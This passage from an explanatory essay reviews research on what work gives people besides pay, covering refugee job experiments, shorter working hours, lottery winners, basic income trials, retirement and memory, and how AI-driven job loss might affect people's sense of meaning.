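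Hussam and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the job had helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, though all the workers had some kind of schedule. The workers talked to hardly any more people than the cash group did, and spent the rest of their time in much the same way. The clearest change was in how valuable they felt to their families. Among men, the job raised this feeling and the cash alone lowered it. The researchers offer this feeling as an explanation only tentatively, because the calendar was the only one of these factors they varied at random.

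The experiment is good evidence that people can benefit from work apart from the pay, at least if they are poor, displaced and short of things to do. It gives less support to the case for learning difficult skills, because the workers learned the job quickly. By the third week, only about 5 per cent of them were making any mistakes. The refugees seem to have benefited from being useful. A man who feels valuable because he earns money for his family could not get that feeling from wages in a post-work world, but he might miss it less if none of his neighbours earned anything either.

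### How few hours are enough

The refugees' job took only seven or eight hours a week. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (*A shorter working week for everyone*, 2019) found that a job of about that length also helps people in Britain. They used a survey that followed nearly 85,000 people between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health when they worked different hours. The table shows the average gain in mental health, on a 36-point scale, when unemployed people found work.

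| Weekly hours in the new job | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| More than 36 and up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

Among people who already had jobs, Kamerāde and colleagues found that no number of working hours was clearly best. They therefore favour sharing out the available work, as Keynes suggested, over leaving some people with none. However, men who had not been looking for work showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week, and women's life satisfaction rose reliably only when they worked 20 to 24 hours.

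Nobody assigned these people their hours, so those who took very short jobs may have been the people such jobs suited. They also lived in a society that respects work. Someone who works one day a week still has six days to fill, but she can name a job when a stranger asks what she does, and some of the benefit may come from that.

### What people do when the money is secure

Lottery winners avoid both the poverty and the stigma of unemployment. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players and compared people whose prizes differed only by luck. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, lowered the winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Winners mostly worked slightly fewer hours, and the effect lasted more than ten years. They were no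 more likely than other players to change occupation and earned less from self-employment, so few seem to have used the money to start a business.

Winners who kept working did not necessarily love their jobs. A million kronor was only about six years' disposable income for a typical Swede, which is not enough for a forty-year-old to retire on. Earnings records also contain no information about whether winners who worked shorter hours were happier or took up an instrument.

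In an American trial that recorded what people did with their time, the research organisation OpenResearch gave a thousand people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. CBS News reported that the larger payments raised recipients' incomes by about 40 per cent. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman believes people may need some form of basic income as AI takes their jobs.

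In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group. Leisure increased more than any other use of their time. The researchers found no clear effect on how many people earned a degree, though younger recipients may have studied more. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that other productive activities did not seem to make up for the reduction in work.

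These results don't show that people would waste their lives if they did not have to work. An extra hour or two a week is too little to learn an instrument, and the recipients knew the payments would stop. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* also reports that single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less, while other recipients' hours did not clearly change. Single parents may have had better uses for that time than practising an instrument.

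Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports more favourable employment results. In its review of more than 40 American cash programmes, full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of those it assessed. But the organisation campaigns for guaranteed income, and it combined randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. The OpenResearch trial is better evidence, and it at least shows that most people keep working when they receive a modest secure income.

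Mark Aguiar and colleagues found in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021) that American men in their twenties had cut their working hours more than older men had since 2000. Between the mid-2000s and the mid-2010s, the younger men spent most of their extra leisure on video games and other recreational computing. The researchers estimated that improvements in this technology explained about half of the increase in leisure. The same could happen on a larger scale if AI makes entertainment more absorbing.

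The hours these men spent at a screen may not have been idle, though. Some games take as much practice as the guitar, and time-use diaries don't record whether a player was mastering a difficult game or passing the time. Many of these men also lived with their parents, so they were not choosing how to live on a secure income of their own.

### Retirement and mental decline

Retirement is the closest most people come to a life without work. Many retired people have a secure income that nobody expects them to justify. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite them as an encouraging example of people who turn to learning, care, nature and their communities. Some do, but Paul and colleagues found that retired people on average reported less social contact and less shared purpose than people with jobs.

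In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis concluded that early retirement also does considerable harm to memory. They compared how many words from a list people in their early sixties could remember in the United States and several European countries. Memory was worse where more people of that age had retired. People whose memory is failing may retire early, so Rohwedder and Willis used differences in pension rules, which individuals don't choose, to test whether retirement itself was the cause.

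They suggested that retired people face fewer mental demands. They also thought that workers who expect to retire early have less reason to keep learning in their fifties. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could cause a similar disinvestment, in which people stop developing a skill because they expect not to need it.

Later researchers disagreed. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello showed in *Mental Retirement and Schooling* (2013) that pension ages were related to how much schooling older people had received. Schooling also affects memory, so it explained a large part of the apparent harm from retiring. Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) used early-retirement offers from American employers to study the effect of retirement. They found no clear harm to white-collar workers' thinking and a possible benefit for blue-collar workers.

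The effect probably depends on the jobs people leave and what they do next. A woman who retires from a monotonous job and learns Italian may face more mental demands than before. But practice mostly improves the ability practised and those close to it, so she is more likely to learn to speak Italian than to become able to remember longer lists of words.

### AI and the jobs people find meaningful

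People who thought their work was worth doing lose more when they stop working. O'Neill and colleagues examined 417 occupations, using a survey in which 2.7 million people said how satisfied they were with their jobs and whether their work made the world a better place. The researchers compared the answers with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation.

The occupations most exposed according to the 2013 estimate were clearly less satisfying and meaningful, and exposure accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences between occupations. In the 2023 estimate, which concerned language models, the more exposed occupations were very slightly more satisfying and meaningful, but exposure accounted for only 1 per cent of the differences. Meaningful jobs are therefore not especially exposed to AI, but they are no longer less exposed than other jobs. O'Neill and colleagues mention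 teachers and therapists among the occupations AI can affect.

The survey of workers dates from 2013 to 2015, and the later estimate of exposure predates today's far more capable models. "Exposure" means that AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality, and this need not eliminate the job. A teacher who spends less time marking may even find her work more meaningful.

O'Neill and colleagues fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", and they prefer to guarantee people jobs in fields such as education, mental health support and environmental restoration. The refugee experiment gives this proposal some support. But Hussam and colleagues told the refugees that aid organisations needed accurate records, and they had little reason to doubt it. If everyone knew that a machine could do a guaranteed job better, the worker would be in much the same position as Suits's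 John Striver, who builds a house that nobody needs.

### Schools, clubs and choirs

Students come closer than retired people to having what a job supplies. In Paul and colleagues' analysis, they scored only 0.18 standard deviations below employed people on Jahoda's five functions combined. Teachers set them goals, lessons are at fixed times, and they see classmates regularly. Paul and colleagues think this supports Jahoda, because education imitates work and prepares people for it. But most students are not paid to study, so this also suggests that an institution can give people much of what a job does without employing them. Most students expect to work later, however, and people who study without that prospect may find it harder to see what a course is for.

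A choir could provide some of the same things for adults. It meets at a set time each week, and if a tenor stays at home, the others have to cover his part. A practice app can also set a timetable, but ignoring it lets nobody down. If the refugees benefited mainly from feeling valuable to someone, this difference matters, and music teachers would help their pupils by finding them somebody to accompany.

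Free time alone does not seem to bring many people to such places. The unemployed villagers of Marienthal borrowed fewer books when they had more time to read, though poverty and worry must have played a part. Keynes recommended "mild preparations" for the age of leisure, including experiments in "the arts of life". Bostrom, who is more optimistic about leisure, also wants schools to prepare people for it. Starting in childhood makes sense because Rawls's principle, that people enjoy using developed abilities, is little help to someone who reaches retirement without any. A school that taught all children to sing or draw reasonably well would give them a skill to return to at sixty, even if they dropped it at fifteen.

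Adults who never had such lessons would need beginners' classes that they could afford and reach, with teachers patient enough to get them through the unpleasant first months. The classes would not have to be difficult to provide company or a reason to leave the house, since a lunch club provides both without requiring practice. People who join choirs may also be healthier and more sociable to begin with, so the cheerfulness of choir members is weak evidence that singing benefits them.

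Researchers could test what the difficulty adds by adapting the refugee experiment. They could randomly offer people with secure incomes a place in either a beginners' choir or a lunch club, with the same hours and amount of company in both. A year later they could compare how the two groups were living and see how many of the singers still wanted to practise.
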